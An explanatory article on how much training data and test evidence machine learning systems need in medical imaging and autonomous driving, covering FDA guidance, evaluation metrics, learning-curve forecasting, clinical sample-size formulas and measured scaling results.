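# How data and resource requirements shape the deployment of machine learning in medicine and autonomous driving

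## Why does a safety-critical system need data twice?

Machine learning is a way of building software from examples rather than written rules. To build a program that recognises tumours or cyclists, a developer gives it thousands of images labelled with the correct answers, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers are close to the correct ones. Engineers call the result a model. Hospitals use such models to look for disease in scans, and driverless cars use them to find other road users and predict where they will go.

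In both fields a mistake can kill someone, so developers need data both to make the model good and to show a regulator, a hospital or the public that the finished system is good enough to use. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, makes the same distinction in its guidance for manufacturers, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It says that the quality, diversity and quantity of data affect how the model behaves after training and how much a test of it is worth. The guidance is not binding and is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported in October that the agency had made finalising it a top priority for the following twelve months.

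### Training, tuning and testing

Developers normally split their examples into three sets. The model learns from the training set. Developers use the tuning set to choose between versions of the model, such as a larger and a smaller network, and they hold back the test set until they have chosen. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from a professional society for regulatory specialists, defines the test set as independent data that is never given to the training algorithm.

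The separation matters because choosing a model by its score on a dataset is a way of fitting it to that dataset. Suppose a team trains twenty versions of a lung-scan classifier, each right 90% of the time, and compares them on the same 200 scans. If the versions make mistakes independently, the best one will score around 94% by luck. The team picks that version, but it would score only about 90% on new scans.

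Most machine learning researchers call the middle set the "validation set", but US device rules use "validation" to mean confirming with objective evidence that a product consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. A start-up that has hit its target on a validation set has done much less work than a manufacturer with a validated device. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers not to use the word for training and tuning.

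Someone also has to annotate the raw data, which means attaching the right answers to it, such as an outline around each car in a video frame or a mark on the part of a scan that contains a tumour. In a medical test, the answers come from a reference standard, the best available evidence of each patient's true condition, such as a biopsy or the verdict of a panel of experts. Experts disagree, so the FDA wants manufacturers to describe how uncertain the standard is and, where it relies on clinicians' judgement, how much those judgements vary.

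Good training data can differ from good test data. A developer may remove incomplete or faulty records from a training set, since this often produces a better model. The FDA accepts processing of test data only if it matches the data the device will receive in use. If the device will have to read blurred images from a clinic's scanner, the test set should include such images.

### What the scores measure

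A benchmark is a fixed test set with a fixed scoring rule, which lets different teams compare their models. Four scores are very common. The medical examples below describe one imaginary test on 1,000 people, ten of whom have a tumour.

| Score | What it measures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Share of all cases the model gets right | It sorts 940 of the 1,000 scans correctly: 94% |
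| Sensitivity | Share of diseased patients it flags | It flags 8 of the 10 patients with a tumour: 80% |
| Specificity | Share of healthy patients it clears | It clears 932 of the 990 healthy people: 94% |
| Mean average precision | How well a detector finds objects without false alarms, averaged over kinds of object | In street scenes it scores 90% on cars and 60% on pedestrians: 75% |

Accuracy is the easiest of these measures to misread. A program that cleared all 1,000 people without looking at any scans would miss every tumour, but its accuracy would be 99%, much higher than that of the model in the table.

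Mean average precision scores a detector, which draws boxes on an image and attaches a confidence to each one. A box typically counts as correct if it overlaps closely enough with a box that an annotator drew. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of real objects that it finds. If the developer keeps only the most confident boxes, precision is usually high and recall is low. Keeping the less confident boxes too finds more of the objects but produces more false alarms. Average precision is the precision averaged over this whole trade-off for one kind of object, and mean average precision is the mean of those scores across all kinds. A detector can therefore have a respectable mean but a poor score on pedestrians, as the table's last row shows.

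### Two requirements on very different scales

The training data requirement is the number of examples a model must train on to reach a stated score. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (Lucas, Acuna and colleagues, 2022) notes that designers may require an object detector to reach a minimum mean average precision before deployment, and that collecting more data is one of the most effective ways to reach it. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier needed roughly 900,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs sorted by subject, to reach 67% accuracy, which was a modest target even in 2022. Developers forecast the requirement by training on smaller sets, fitting a curve to the scores, often a power law, and extending it.

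The evidence requirement is the amount of testing needed to show, at a stated confidence level, that a finished system meets a safety or accuracy target. It depends mostly on how rare the failures are.

A classifier at 67% accuracy makes 33 errors per hundred images. A much better one might make a single error per hundred, and 10,000 test images would be plenty to establish that: the testers would expect about 100 errors, give or take ten or so. Road deaths are another matter. According to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency, an estimated 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. The latest official figures, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* of November 2026, are 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02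 for January to June. (The first half of the year has run below the full-year rate every year since 2014, so the 2026 figure will probably rise a little.)

Road traffic causes roughly one death per hundred million miles. At the 2025 rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need more than 7,500 years to cover the average distance per death. A fleet exactly as dangerous as ordinary traffic would have about a 90% chance of driving ten million miles without killing anyone, so a clean record of that length shows very little about the fleet's death rate.

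There is no simple conversion between a detector's error rate per image and a death rate per mile. A camera that takes ten images a second records about 1,200 per mile at 30 miles an hour, or roughly a hundred billion between one death and the next. A detector that went wrong on one image in a hundred would make about a billion mistakes over that distance. Nearly all of them would be harmless, because the pedestrian is still there to be detected in the next image a tenth of a second later, or because the missed object was a parked car on the far side of the street. The deadly case is a rare run of mistakes that comes at the wrong moment and lasts long enough that the car fails to brake. An error rate per image does not measure how mistakes cluster or how the rest of the car responds to them.

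In medicine the numbers are smaller, but only people who have the disease can be used to measure sensitivity. The 80% in the table is based on ten patients, so one more miss would have made it 70%. To find 200 tumours in the same population, testers would have to scan about 20,000 people.

A developer also can't save money by using the training data as evidence that the model works. Suppose every photograph of a melanoma in the training set includes a ruler, because the clinic measures suspicious moles. The model may learn to recognise rulers instead of melanomas, and if the test photographs come from the same clinic, it will still pass. This is why the FDA says that test data should generally come from different sites than the development data and be kept from the people who build the model.

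Adding training data can also invalidate evidence that a developer already has, because retraining produces a new version of the model and the earlier tests were of the old one. The FDA asks manufacturers to list any differences between the tested and released versions, and to assess how those differences could affect safety and effectiveness.

### What a wrong estimate costs

Training requires examples, annotators' time and computing. Testing requires vehicles and safety drivers for autonomous driving, or patients who agree to join a trial and doctors who confirm their diagnoses for medicine. Both take time, and money can shorten only some of it. Hiring more annotators speeds up labeling, but extra funding doesn't shorten a study that has to follow patients for five years.

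Even routine work requires large amounts of data and labor. Lucas and colleagues consider a driving data set of 100,000 images with ten cars in each, and assume that outlining one car takes 15 to 40 seconds. Outlining every car would then take between 170 and 460 days of round-the-clock work, or about 520 to 1,390 eight-hour days. Computing power is also a constraint. When they studied how well developers can forecast their data needs, they simulated most of the process from scores they had already measured, because retraining a model for every case would have required too much computation.

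Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, put prices on a wrong forecast. They imagine a start-up that has five years to build an object detector for autonomous vehicles. It must exceed 95% mean average precision on a fixed validation set or lose $1 million in expected profit, and each image costs about $1 to collect and label. At the start of every year the company decides how many images to buy. It then trains the model, checks the score, and stops if it has reached the target. The total cost is

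cost = c × (images bought) + P, where P applies only if the model misses the target,

with c = $1 and P = $1,000,000.

If the true requirement is 300,000 new images, a company that buys 400,000 wastes $100,000, while one that runs out of time at 290,000 saves $10,000 but loses the $1 million. At these prices, it makes sense to overshoot unless the detector needs more than a million new images, in which case the cheapest option is to buy none and drop the project.

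An underestimate in an early year is less serious, since the company can buy more data the next year, but it still pays for the delay and for another season of managing drivers who record video. In medical imaging, as Mahmood and colleagues point out, another round means more expensive clinician time, and in the worst case the team pays for data before learning that the project was never feasible. Good forecasts are also hard to make. In the ImageNet example, Lucas and colleagues fitted several curves to results from 600,000 images. The curves predicted accuracy at 900,000 images to within 1 to 6 percentage points, but they misjudged the number of images needed by 120,000 to 310,000.

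Developers tend to discover that they misjudged how much evidence they need only after spending most of the budget. A trial with too few patients can produce a result that fits a useful device and a useless one equally well, and the developer then has to recruit again. A trial or road test much larger than necessary keeps a working system from people it would have helped. Releasing a system on thin evidence puts patients and road users at risk, though they had no part in estimating how much evidence was needed.

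None of that appears in the start-up's formula, which includes a cost for each image and a penalty for missing the target but no cost for a crash. This is reasonable for the problem Mahmood and colleagues set out to solve. But the start-up's problem, as they define it, ends once the detector passes 95%, before anyone has shown that the car is safe.

### Where the evidence applies

Evidence that a system is safe applies only to some conditions. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its developer intends it to operate, such as dry city streets below 40 miles an hour. Test miles on those streets are weak evidence about the system's safety on a snowy motorway. The nearest medical counterpart is a device's intended use, which covers the patients, the users and the clinical setting.

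Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it meets in use. An FDA glossary calls such change over time "data drift", and its examples include changes in patient demographics, disease trends and data collection methods. A driving model also faces distribution shift when a city rebuilds a junction, and its old test score does not reflect the change.

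Suppose a team forecasts exactly how much training data it needs, buys the 300,000 images and reaches its 95% target. Someone still has to decide whether the car may carry passengers without a driver, or whether a hospital may use a system built the same way. How much of that decision can rest on the forecast, and what must that person find out by other means?

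## How do developers estimate how much training data a target accuracy needs?

To estimate how much data they need, developers plot a model's error against the number of training examples, then extrapolate this learning curve until it reaches the target error.

Suppose a team has 10,000 labelled training images and wants a classifier that is wrong on no more than 3% of new ones. The usual procedure has six steps:

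1. Draw training subsets of increasing size, such as 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 images, each containing the one before.
2. Train a fresh copy of the model on each subset and record its error on the same tuning set.
3. Fit a curve to these points.
4. Solve the curve for the number of images at which the error reaches 3%.
5. Collect and label the missing images, retrain the model and measure its error.
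6. If the error is still above 3%, add the new point to the others, refit the curve and go back to step 4.

The first four steps require little except computing time, because the team has already labelled these images. The team spends most of its money on step 5, and the amount depends heavily on the curve it chose in step 3.

### The power law and its inverse

The most common choice is a power law:

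error = c + a × n^(-b)

Here n is the number of training examples and c is the error floor, the error that remains however much data of the same kind the team adds. (The c in the start-up's cost formula was a price per image and has nothing to do with this one.) A floor can exist because some images are too blurred to classify, or because some of the labels are wrong. The number a sets the size of the error that more data can remove, and b, usually between 0 and 1, sets how fast it shrinks. Solving for n gives the training data requirement:

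n = (a / (target − c))^(1/b)

The difference between the target and the floor is the excess error that the team can tolerate. With a = 1, b = 0.3 and a floor of 2%, the formula gives these requirements:

| Target error | Excess over the floor | Examples needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 2 points | About 460,000 |
| 3% | 1 point | About 4.6 million |
| 2.5% | 0.5 points | About 47 million |
| 2% | 0 | No number is enough |

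Each halving of the excess error multiplies the amount of data required by 2^(1/0.3), or about ten. No amount of extra data would reduce the error to 2%, though a manager who saw four million extra images reduce it from 4% to 3% might budget for another four million to reach that target.

The exponent b varies widely between problems. *Addressing the Challenge of Defining Valid Proteomic Biomarkers and Classifiers* gives a fitted curve for a program that uses proteins to distinguish men's samples from women's: error = 0.02 + 1.052 × n^(-0.597). The floor and a are almost the same as in the table, but b is twice as large. This curve reaches a 10% error at about 75 samples. Extended to 3%, it gives about 2,400 samples, compared with 4.6 million using the table's values.

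### How a small mistake becomes a large one

The inverse formula magnifies any mistake in the excess error. Write e for the excess, so that n = (a/e)^(1/b). Taking logarithms gives

ln n = (1/b) × (ln a − ln e).

If e is wrong by some small percentage, n is therefore wrong by about 1/b times that percentage, in the opposite direction. For b = 0.3 the multiplier is 3.3. A team whose true excess is 10% smaller than it thinks will need about 42% more data. (The multiplier alone would give 33%, because it is exact only for tiny changes.)

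The excess is also easy to get wrong because it is the difference between two small numbers. If the floor in the example is 2.5% instead of 2%, the excess at a 3% target falls from one percentage point to half a point, and the requirement rises from 4.6 million examples to 47 million.

That comparison is a little unfair because it changes only the floor, and fitting a curve with a higher floor would also change a and b. A second curve with a floor of 2.5%, a = 1.09 and b = 0.318 stays within 0.04 percentage points of the first between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. On a tuning set of 10,000 images, chance alone typically moves a measured error of 10% by about 0.3 points. The team therefore probably can't tell from its pilot data which curve is right, yet the first gives 4.6 million examples for the 3% target and the second gives more than 22 million.

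### Following the curve in practice

Most earlier work was on how well a fitted curve predicts a model's score. Lucas and colleagues, at the chip company NVIDIA, studied what happens when a team buys data based on that prediction. In their problem, the team has an initial data set, a target score and a limited number of collection rounds, and it must reach the target with as few new examples as possible. They compared four families of curves. In the table, n is again the number of examples, and p, q and r are numbers the team fits to its results.

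| Curve | Predicted score, in percent | Among the two most pessimistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power law | p·n^q + r | 0 of 21 comparisons |
| Logarithmic | p·log(n + q) + r | 7 of 21 |
| Algebraic root | 100n / (1 + (p·n)^q)^(1/q) + r | 13 of 21 |
| Arctangent | (200/π)·arctan(p·n·π/2 + q) + r | 19 of 21 |

A pessimistic curve predicts too low a score and so too large a data requirement. An optimistic one does the reverse.

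The researchers tried the curves on seven computer vision tasks. Three were image classification, two were object detection, and two were segmentation, in which a model marks the area each kind of object occupies. Three of the seven tasks used driving data. The full training sets ranged from 7,000 to about 1.3 million images.

When the curves were fitted using half of a data set, at least one always predicted the remaining scores to within a point on average. Predictions using only a tenth were much worse, with typical errors on ImageNet of about 3 points for the arctangent, 24 for the power law and 60 for the algebraic root.

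The arctangent had the best record of predicting scores, but a team that relied on it to reach 67% accuracy would have collected about 4.5 million images in the first round, when about 900,000 would have been enough. This is probably because the arctangent levels off, and where a curve is nearly flat, a small error in the predicted score becomes a large error in the number of images. The fits to 600,000 images had the same problem on a smaller scale, missing the requirement by 120,000 to 310,000. Choosing the curve that has best predicted scores is therefore a poor way to decide how much data to collect.

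The other three curves usually underestimated how much data was needed. An underestimate is easier to fix than an overestimate, because a team that has collected too little data can measure its new score, refit the curve and collect more. For the hardest ImageNet target, a team using the power law would have collected 43% of the necessary data with one round of collection, 77% with three and 85% with five.

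To close the remaining gap, Lucas and colleagues aimed slightly above the real target. They chose the margin by replaying the collection process on CIFAR10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and finding the smallest margin that would have met every target there. They then used that margin on the other tasks. With this correction and five rounds of collection, the three optimistic curves led to between 1.03 and 2.5 times the minimum amount of data. For the hardest ImageNet target, the amount collected using the power law rose from 85% of the minimum to 107%.

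The correction works badly without the extra rounds. On one driving task, a single round with the power law produced 58% of the necessary data without the correction and more than 24 times the necessary amount with it. A team with only one round left can fit several curves and use the smallest and largest estimates as a range. For 3D object detection, that range contained the true requirement 83% to 91% of the time, but it typically ran from a little over half the true number to about 30 times it, which is too wide to be much help in budgeting.

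These results come from a simulation that was easier than a real project in some ways. The researchers trained each model on a limited number of subset sizes, joined the scores with straight lines and treated the resulting curve as the truth. They also kept the model and the way of choosing examples fixed, while a real team may switch to a better network between rounds or look specifically for the cases its model gets wrong. In later work on collection costs, the same group kept the curves and added prices.

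The data needed to reach a target can be harder to forecast for one kind of object, such as bicycles, than for the average across all kinds. The researchers fitted separate curves to each kind of object in a driving data set. The scores for bicycles, trucks and construction vehicles sometimes fell slightly as the training set grew, and none of the four curves can model a decrease.

### Older and newer ways to fit the curve

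Forecasting of this kind is much older than modern image classifiers. The doctoral thesis *Seer* (Kadie, 1995) traces the fitting of learning curves back to 1919, when the psychologist L. L. Thurstone compared 40 curve shapes with people's progress in learning to type.

Seer was a program that forecast how many labelled cases another program would need to reach a given accuracy, and the highest accuracy it could reach with unlimited cases (its ceiling). For a set of patients with hearing problems, Seer forecast that an accuracy of 78.8% would require 218 cases and that the ceiling was 86.2%. The forecast of 218 cases turned out to be very close. The ceiling, which is one minus the error floor, was harder to estimate. When Kadie used 30 different samples of 100 cases, one version of the method gave ceilings with a standard deviation of about 10 points, compared with 1.4 points when using all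 the available cases.

Kadie also described an experiment by Gaines on how the quality of the cases changes the number needed. A program for contact lens decisions could learn satisfactory rules from 18 critical cases picked by an expert. It needed 90 if the cases were merely correct and representative, and 1,970 if a tenth of the cases contained errors and each had one irrelevant attribute on average. A learning curve therefore describes a particular way of collecting and labelling examples, and a team that changes its method halfway through should expect a different curve.

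Figueroa, Zeng-Treitler and colleagues (2012) applied the power law to medical text in *Predicting sample size required for classification performance*. Most of their learning curves came from programs that classified whether a patient smoked, using sentences from hospital discharge summaries. They gave later points on a curve more weight, reasoning that a score from a larger training set better predicts the next one. This outperformed an unweighted fit, and between 80 and 560 annotated examples were enough to bring the average forecasting error below one percentage point.

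Those numbers are encouragingly small, but each point on the curves was an average of 100 training runs, with examples drawn from a pool of thousands. A team that has labelled only 80 sentences cannot average over 100 different sets of 80, so its points will scatter more and its forecast will probably be worse.

The power law also may not hold for small pilots. Many developers now start from a model already trained on a large general dataset, so they may have as few as five examples of each class. Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, found that learning curves tend to bend at this stage. A power law with no floor is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales, but the measured errors followed a curve at first and straightened out only with more data.

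The piecewise power law fits a quadratic to the early part of the learning curve and a straight line to the rest. A pilot usually has too few points to show where the curve changes from one to the other, so a second model predicts this from the learning curves of other data sets. *scClassify*, a method for identifying types of cell, uses two power laws for much the same reason. In one example, an ordinary power law overestimated the data requirement 12-fold and the piecewise version 1.9-fold. The piecewise overestimate fell to 1.2-fold when the first round of data collection was limited to the range where the forecast was still fairly certain and the curve was then refitted. The piecewise curve reduced the average error in predicted scores by 37% across 16 classification data sets and by 33% across 10 detection data sets.

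Jain and colleagues also tried to reproduce some of the earlier NVIDIA results. On CIFAR10, the ordinary power law's typical forecasting error was 0.9 points in their experiment, compared with 39 in the original. The arctangent had forecast better than the power law in the original experiment but did worse in theirs. They warn that the two experiments used different subsets and training settings. Even so, a curve's success in someone else's comparison is a poor reason to choose it.

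A single fitted curve also doesn't show how wrong its forecast might be. In *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets*, Harvey, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced it with a range of plausible curves, using a statistical tool called a Gaussian process. The range is centered on a power law and widens as the forecast moves away from the pilot data. Medical experts can supply a minimum for the error floor, and the best score in the pilot supplies a maximum.

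Harvey and colleagues tested the method on medical images, using pilot sets of 60 to 360 images to forecast performance with up to 20,000. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. For the two largest data sets, they checked how often the real AUC fell inside a range that should have contained it 95% of the time. At 20,000 images, it did so essentially every time in six of seven tasks, so those ranges were somewhat too wide. In the seventh task, finding fluid around the lungs, it did so only 49% of the time, and never without the method's built-in assumptions about the floor and the spread.

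A range that fails half the time on one task in seven is still more useful than a single number, because a funder can see from it that 360 images may be too few to justify paying for 20,000.

### Formulas for clinical prediction models

Medical statisticians have a separate method for clinical prediction models, which are usually equations that turn a few facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and tumour grade, into a risk estimate. Developers of these models often have to name a sample size before they have recruited anyone, so they have no pilot data from which to draw a learning curve.

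For decades, developers of clinical prediction models relied on a rule of thumb that they needed at least ten patients with the outcome for every parameter in the equation. (A tumour grade with three levels counts as two parameters.) In 2020, Riley, Ensor and colleagues argued in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model* that no single ratio can be right, and noted that other researchers had proposed ratios from below 10 to 50. They set out four requirements to replace the rule. The developer calculates the number of patients needed to meet each one and uses the largest.

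The table applies them to a model with 20 candidate parameters, an outcome that occurs in 30% of patients, and an expected R² of 0.1. R² measures the share of variation between patients that the model explains.

| Requirement | Patients needed |
| --- | --- |
| Estimate the overall share with the outcome to within 5 percentage points | 323 |
| Keep the average error in patients' predicted risks to 5 points | About 880 |
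| Limit overfitting to 10% | 1,698 |
| Keep the model's apparent fit close to its fit in new patients | About 530 |

An overfitted model gives risks that are too extreme: too high for patients at high risk, and too low for those at low risk. Statisticians can correct for this by shrinking the predictions towards the average, and the third requirement says that the necessary shrinkage should be no more than 10%. Its formula for P parameters is

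n = P / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)), with S = 0.9.

With 20 parameters and an R² of 0.1, this gives 1,698 patients, including about 25 with the outcome for each parameter. The old rule would have required only 667 patients.

This formula is much less sensitive to errors in its inputs than the inverted power law. If the true R² is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the number of patients required roughly doubles, to about 3,500. But the formula solves an easier problem, because it only estimates how many patients a developer needs to avoid overestimating the performance of a model of the expected strength. A model can meet that standard and still predict rather poorly.

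Developers can also misuse the method by counting too few parameters. *Development and validation of a prognostic score for TIPS placement*, a study of patients with cirrhosis, used it to justify a minimum of 595 patients and enrolled 925. The calculation counted only the seven parameters in the final equation, but Riley and colleagues say developers should count every candidate parameter they considered, including those they dropped. On the same assumptions, 925 patients are enough for only ten candidate parameters.

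Many developers do not calculate how much data they need. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a systematic review, found that nine of 119 studies published in July 2020 had justified their sample size. The reviewers could calculate a minimum sample size for 94 of the studies, and 73% of those had used fewer patients.

The formula can give too small a sample size when the model is expected to be very good. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, tested it on simulated patients and equations with ten parameters. Its estimates were about right when the AUC was moderate, but increasingly too low as the AUC rose towards 0.90. They attribute this to very strong predictors, which can separate the sick from the healthy almost perfectly in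 a small sample, pushing the fitted risks towards 0 or 1. They advise developers to use the formula as a starting point and check it by simulation.

Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) present pmsims, a software package for such simulations, in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*. The developer describes the patients, the model and the performance measure. The package then generates artificial patients, trains the model many times on samples of different sizes, and builds a learning curve from the results. By default, it looks for the smallest sample at which 80% of the trained models reach the target. A developer who will train only one model on one sample may reasonably prefer this to the more lenient requirement that the models reach the target on average.

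The developer must also enter into pmsims the score the model would reach with a very large sample, and how far below that score is acceptable. The first value has to be assumed, because it is hard to estimate from a pilot. Estimates of the required sample can vary widely between methods. In one example with ten predictors and an outcome in 6.3% of patients, they ranged from 200 to 6,000 patients for ordinary regression, and machine learning models needed about five to ten times as many on average. Some of that spread is harmless, because the methods are designed for different goals, but pmsims and another simulation package gave 3,510 and 940 patients for the same goal. Their estimates were much closer in the two other examples.

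All these calculations assume fairly simple and complete data. Shamsutdinova and colleagues note that current methods do not easily handle repeated measurements or patients grouped by hospital. Patients from the same hospital resemble one another, so they provide less information than the same number of independent patients. Shamsutdinova and colleagues also found little guidance on missing data, which *Incorporating Missing Data Considerations into Sample Size Calculations* (2026) has since addressed.

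### Choosing a method

A developer who plans a regression equation with few predictors and has no data yet can sensibly start with the four requirements. A developer who expects an AUC near 0.9, or who plans to use machine learning, should add a simulation. If the disease is too rare to provide enough patients, the simplest remedy may be to use fewer predictors. *A practical solution to estimate the sample size required* calculates that models of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, require 1,397 patients, and suggests reducing the number of predictors as one way to lower that requirement.

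These formulas are little use for a network that reads scans or video, because it may have millions of adjustable parameters and no short list of predictors to count. Its developers need to fit a learning curve to results from labelled pilot data. A plain power law is a reasonable first choice if the pilot has well over a handful of examples per class. With fewer, the piecewise version is better. A team that can collect data in several rounds should start with an optimistic curve and correct it as the scores come in. A team that has to commit its whole budget at once needs a range of estimates, and should be suspicious if that range is narrow.

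The pilot data must also resemble the data that the team will buy. Ten thousand consecutive frames from a few drives contain far less variety than 10,000 frames from different streets, so a curve fitted to the first set may poorly predict how much the second would improve accuracy.

If the target is close to the estimated error floor, none of these methods will give an estimate worth budgeting for. The team would do better to test whether it can lower the floor, perhaps by having a second expert check a few hundred labels or adding another camera angle, and then measure a new learning curve.

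## What do measured learning curves show in medicine and driving?

Researchers have measured learning curves for CT scans, retinal photographs and driving software, and in two cases they collected enough extra data to check forecasts. Most of those forecasts were too optimistic. In driving, some teams found that a model can keep getting better at predicting what a human driver would do without getting better at driving.

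### Medical images

An early attempt came from radiologists and engineers at Massachusetts General Hospital. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *How Much Data Is Needed*, trained a network to recognise which of six body regions a CT image showed, such as the brain or the pelvis. They used 5 to 200 training images per region, repeated each run ten times and tested on 6,000 new images. Accuracy rose from 8% with five images per region to 90% with 100 and 95.7% with 200. (Guessing would have given 17%. The network did worse than that at first, probably because an answer counted only if its confidence was above 95%.)

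The team fitted a power law, giving most of the weight to the last two points and assuming an error floor of zero. The curve predicted 98% accuracy with 1,000 images per region, but the measured accuracy was 97.25%. The error rate was therefore 2.75%, over a third higher than the predicted 2%.

The curve also predicted that 4,092 images per region would bring accuracy to 99.5%, which seems doubtful. Between 200 and 1,000 images, the measured error fell only from 4.33% to 2.75%. A power law fitted to those two points, also assuming no floor on the error, would reach 0.5% at about 420,000 images per region. Two points are too few for a reliable forecast, so 420,000 isn't a better estimate, but a figure that can grow a hundredfold after one new measurement is not much use for budgeting.

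Google researchers measured a much longer curve the following year. Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, trained a network to find diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, in photographs of the eye. They drew nested subsets from 103,698 training images and held sensitivity at 97%. They then compared each model's specificity with that of the model trained on everything. *Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems* lists the individual points:

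| Training images | Specificity, relative to the full set |
| --- | --- |
| 207 | 38% |
| 2,073 | 61% |
| 10,369 | 77% |
| 20,739 | 86% |
| 31,109 | 91% |
| 41,479 | 98% |
| 51,849 | 100% |
| 62,218 | 96% |
| 72,588 | 97% |
| 82,958 | 100% |
| 93,328 | 99% |
| 103,698 | 100% |

Gulshan and colleagues reported that the learning curve levelled off at about 60,000 images, of which roughly 17,000 showed disease serious enough to refer to a specialist. Results after that vary by up to four percentage points, so the curve may well have levelled off nearer 45,000.

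The tuning images came from the same collection as the training images, so the curve shows only that more photographs of the same kind had stopped helping. Gulshan and colleagues note that photographs from new clinics might still have improved the model.

Part of an apparent error floor can also come from the test labels. Ophthalmologists had graded each tuning image about 4.5 times on average. Using only one grade per tuning image lowered the same model's measured performance by 36%. Extra grades on the training images did not have a similar effect.

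*Deep Learning Fundus Image Analysis for Diabetic Retinopathy and Macular Edema Grading* describes a similar network that did as well or better with less than a quarter of the training images used in earlier leading work. Its developers had tried to balance healthy and diseased eyes and to include as many severe cases as possible. They tested the network on their own private collection, so the comparison is loose. Still, recognising this disease clearly does not always require 60,000 images.

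A model's performance can also plateau well before it is good enough. In *Deep learning to detect macular atrophy in wet age-related macular degeneration*, researchers trained a network to outline areas in retinal scans where tissue had wasted away. Its Dice score, which measures how far two outlines overlap and is 1 for a perfect match, levelled off at 0.706 with fewer than 1,800 training images. They concluded that the sample was large enough but that performance needed to improve, so more of the same scans probably wouldn't have helped.

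### Pre-training on unlabelled scans

Many recent medical models need both unlabelled and labelled training data. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) explains that large labelled collections are hard to obtain, so developers have turned to training on unlabelled images first. For example, the model might learn to fill in hidden parts of a scan. Developers then adapt this general-purpose model, called a foundation model, to a particular disease using a smaller labelled set. A team can plot a separate learning curve for each kind of data.

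*3D Foundation Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography* (2025) reports a curve of the first type. The researchers pre-trained models on 10%, 30% and 100% of their head scans, and the models trained on more scans detected disease better. On the small CQ500 data set, however, the score hardly changed between 10% and 30%, then jumped at 100%. A team that had stopped at 30% would have seen a plateau and might have decided that more scans were a waste of money. Three sizes are also too few to check a forecast properly, because a power law with a floor has three adjustable numbers and can usually fit three falling errors exactly.

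Fuller analyses have only recently appeared in medical imaging. *Compute-Optimal Network Design for Echocardiography Myocardial Segmentation and Perfusion Quantification* (2026) applies power laws to networks that outline the heart muscle in ultrasound images. It reports finding no earlier neural scaling studies on medical images, although *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) had appeared nine months before. The ultrasound researchers hypothesise that a network that beats another on one data set will also beat it on similar data sets. If they are right, a hospital could choose a network using someone else's curves, but it would still need its own data to estimate the network's accuracy on its patients.

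### Eight thousand hours of driving

NVIDIA had enough driving data to check its forecasts. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 8,000 hours of recordings from over ten countries. The network takes camera images and outputs the path the car should follow, and it learns by imitating the path the human driver took. The researchers trained it on ten nested data sets, doubling in size from 16 hours to 8,192, and tested it on regions that supplied no training data.

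The main measure was the distance between where the network predicted the car would be in three seconds and where the driver actually took it. Doubling the training data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error by 2.4 centimetres, from 0.936 metres to 0.912.

The researchers tested their forecasts by fitting curves to the errors from data sets of up to 2,048 hours. They then used the curves to calculate how much data the network would need to match the errors measured with the two largest data sets.

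| Type of driving | Forecast when 4,096 hours were needed | Forecast when 8,192 hours were needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All driving | 2,593 | 4,793 |
| Keeping in lane | 2,609 | 4,931 |
| Changing lanes | 2,879 | 10,000 |
| Turning | 1,961 | 2,789 |

Seven of the eight forecasts were too low, and the worst was about a third of the true requirement. The errors were this large even though the study compared four curves, most of them more flexible than a plain power law, and chose the one that best predicted data sets it had not been fitted to. The forecasts also extrapolated by a factor of only two to four.

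The curve refitted to all ten dataset sizes predicts that reducing the error by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours of recording, a 3% reduction about 29,000 and a 5% reduction about 273,000. A hundred cars recording for eight hours a day would need almost a year to collect 273,000 hours.

Naumann and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but it arises because their fitted curve levels off at an error floor. That floor is only about 6.6% below the error at 8,192 hours, so under the curve a 5% improvement would close three quarters of the remaining gap, and no amount of data would produce a 7% improvement.

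At least, it would be impossible for that network. With an image-processing component about twice as large, the network matched the original's lowest error using roughly 3,000 hours of data, 63% less than the original needed. For lane changes, it needed 78% less. The error floor was therefore due at least partly to the small size of the original network, and the 273,000-hour requirement was for improving a model that was too small for its data.

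The overall curve also mostly reflects lane keeping, which made up 91.8% of the data. Adding two side cameras barely changed the average error, but it improved lane changes and turns by 4% to 5% in a comparison using 512 hours of data. A developer who looked only at the average might have decided that the extra cameras were useless.

### From prediction to driving

All of these results are open-loop, meaning the researchers compared the network's output with a recording and the network never controlled a car. In a closed-loop test, the output moves the vehicle, which changes what its cameras capture next.

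Naumann and colleagues ran closed-loop tests in a simulator, on two motorway scenarios with little traffic. They measured how far the car travelled on average before it left the drivable area. This distance increased with training data up to 256 hours, then stayed at around one kilometre, even with 32 times as much data. Enlarging the part of the network that plans the path did not help, and neither did altering the training images to look more like the simulator's.

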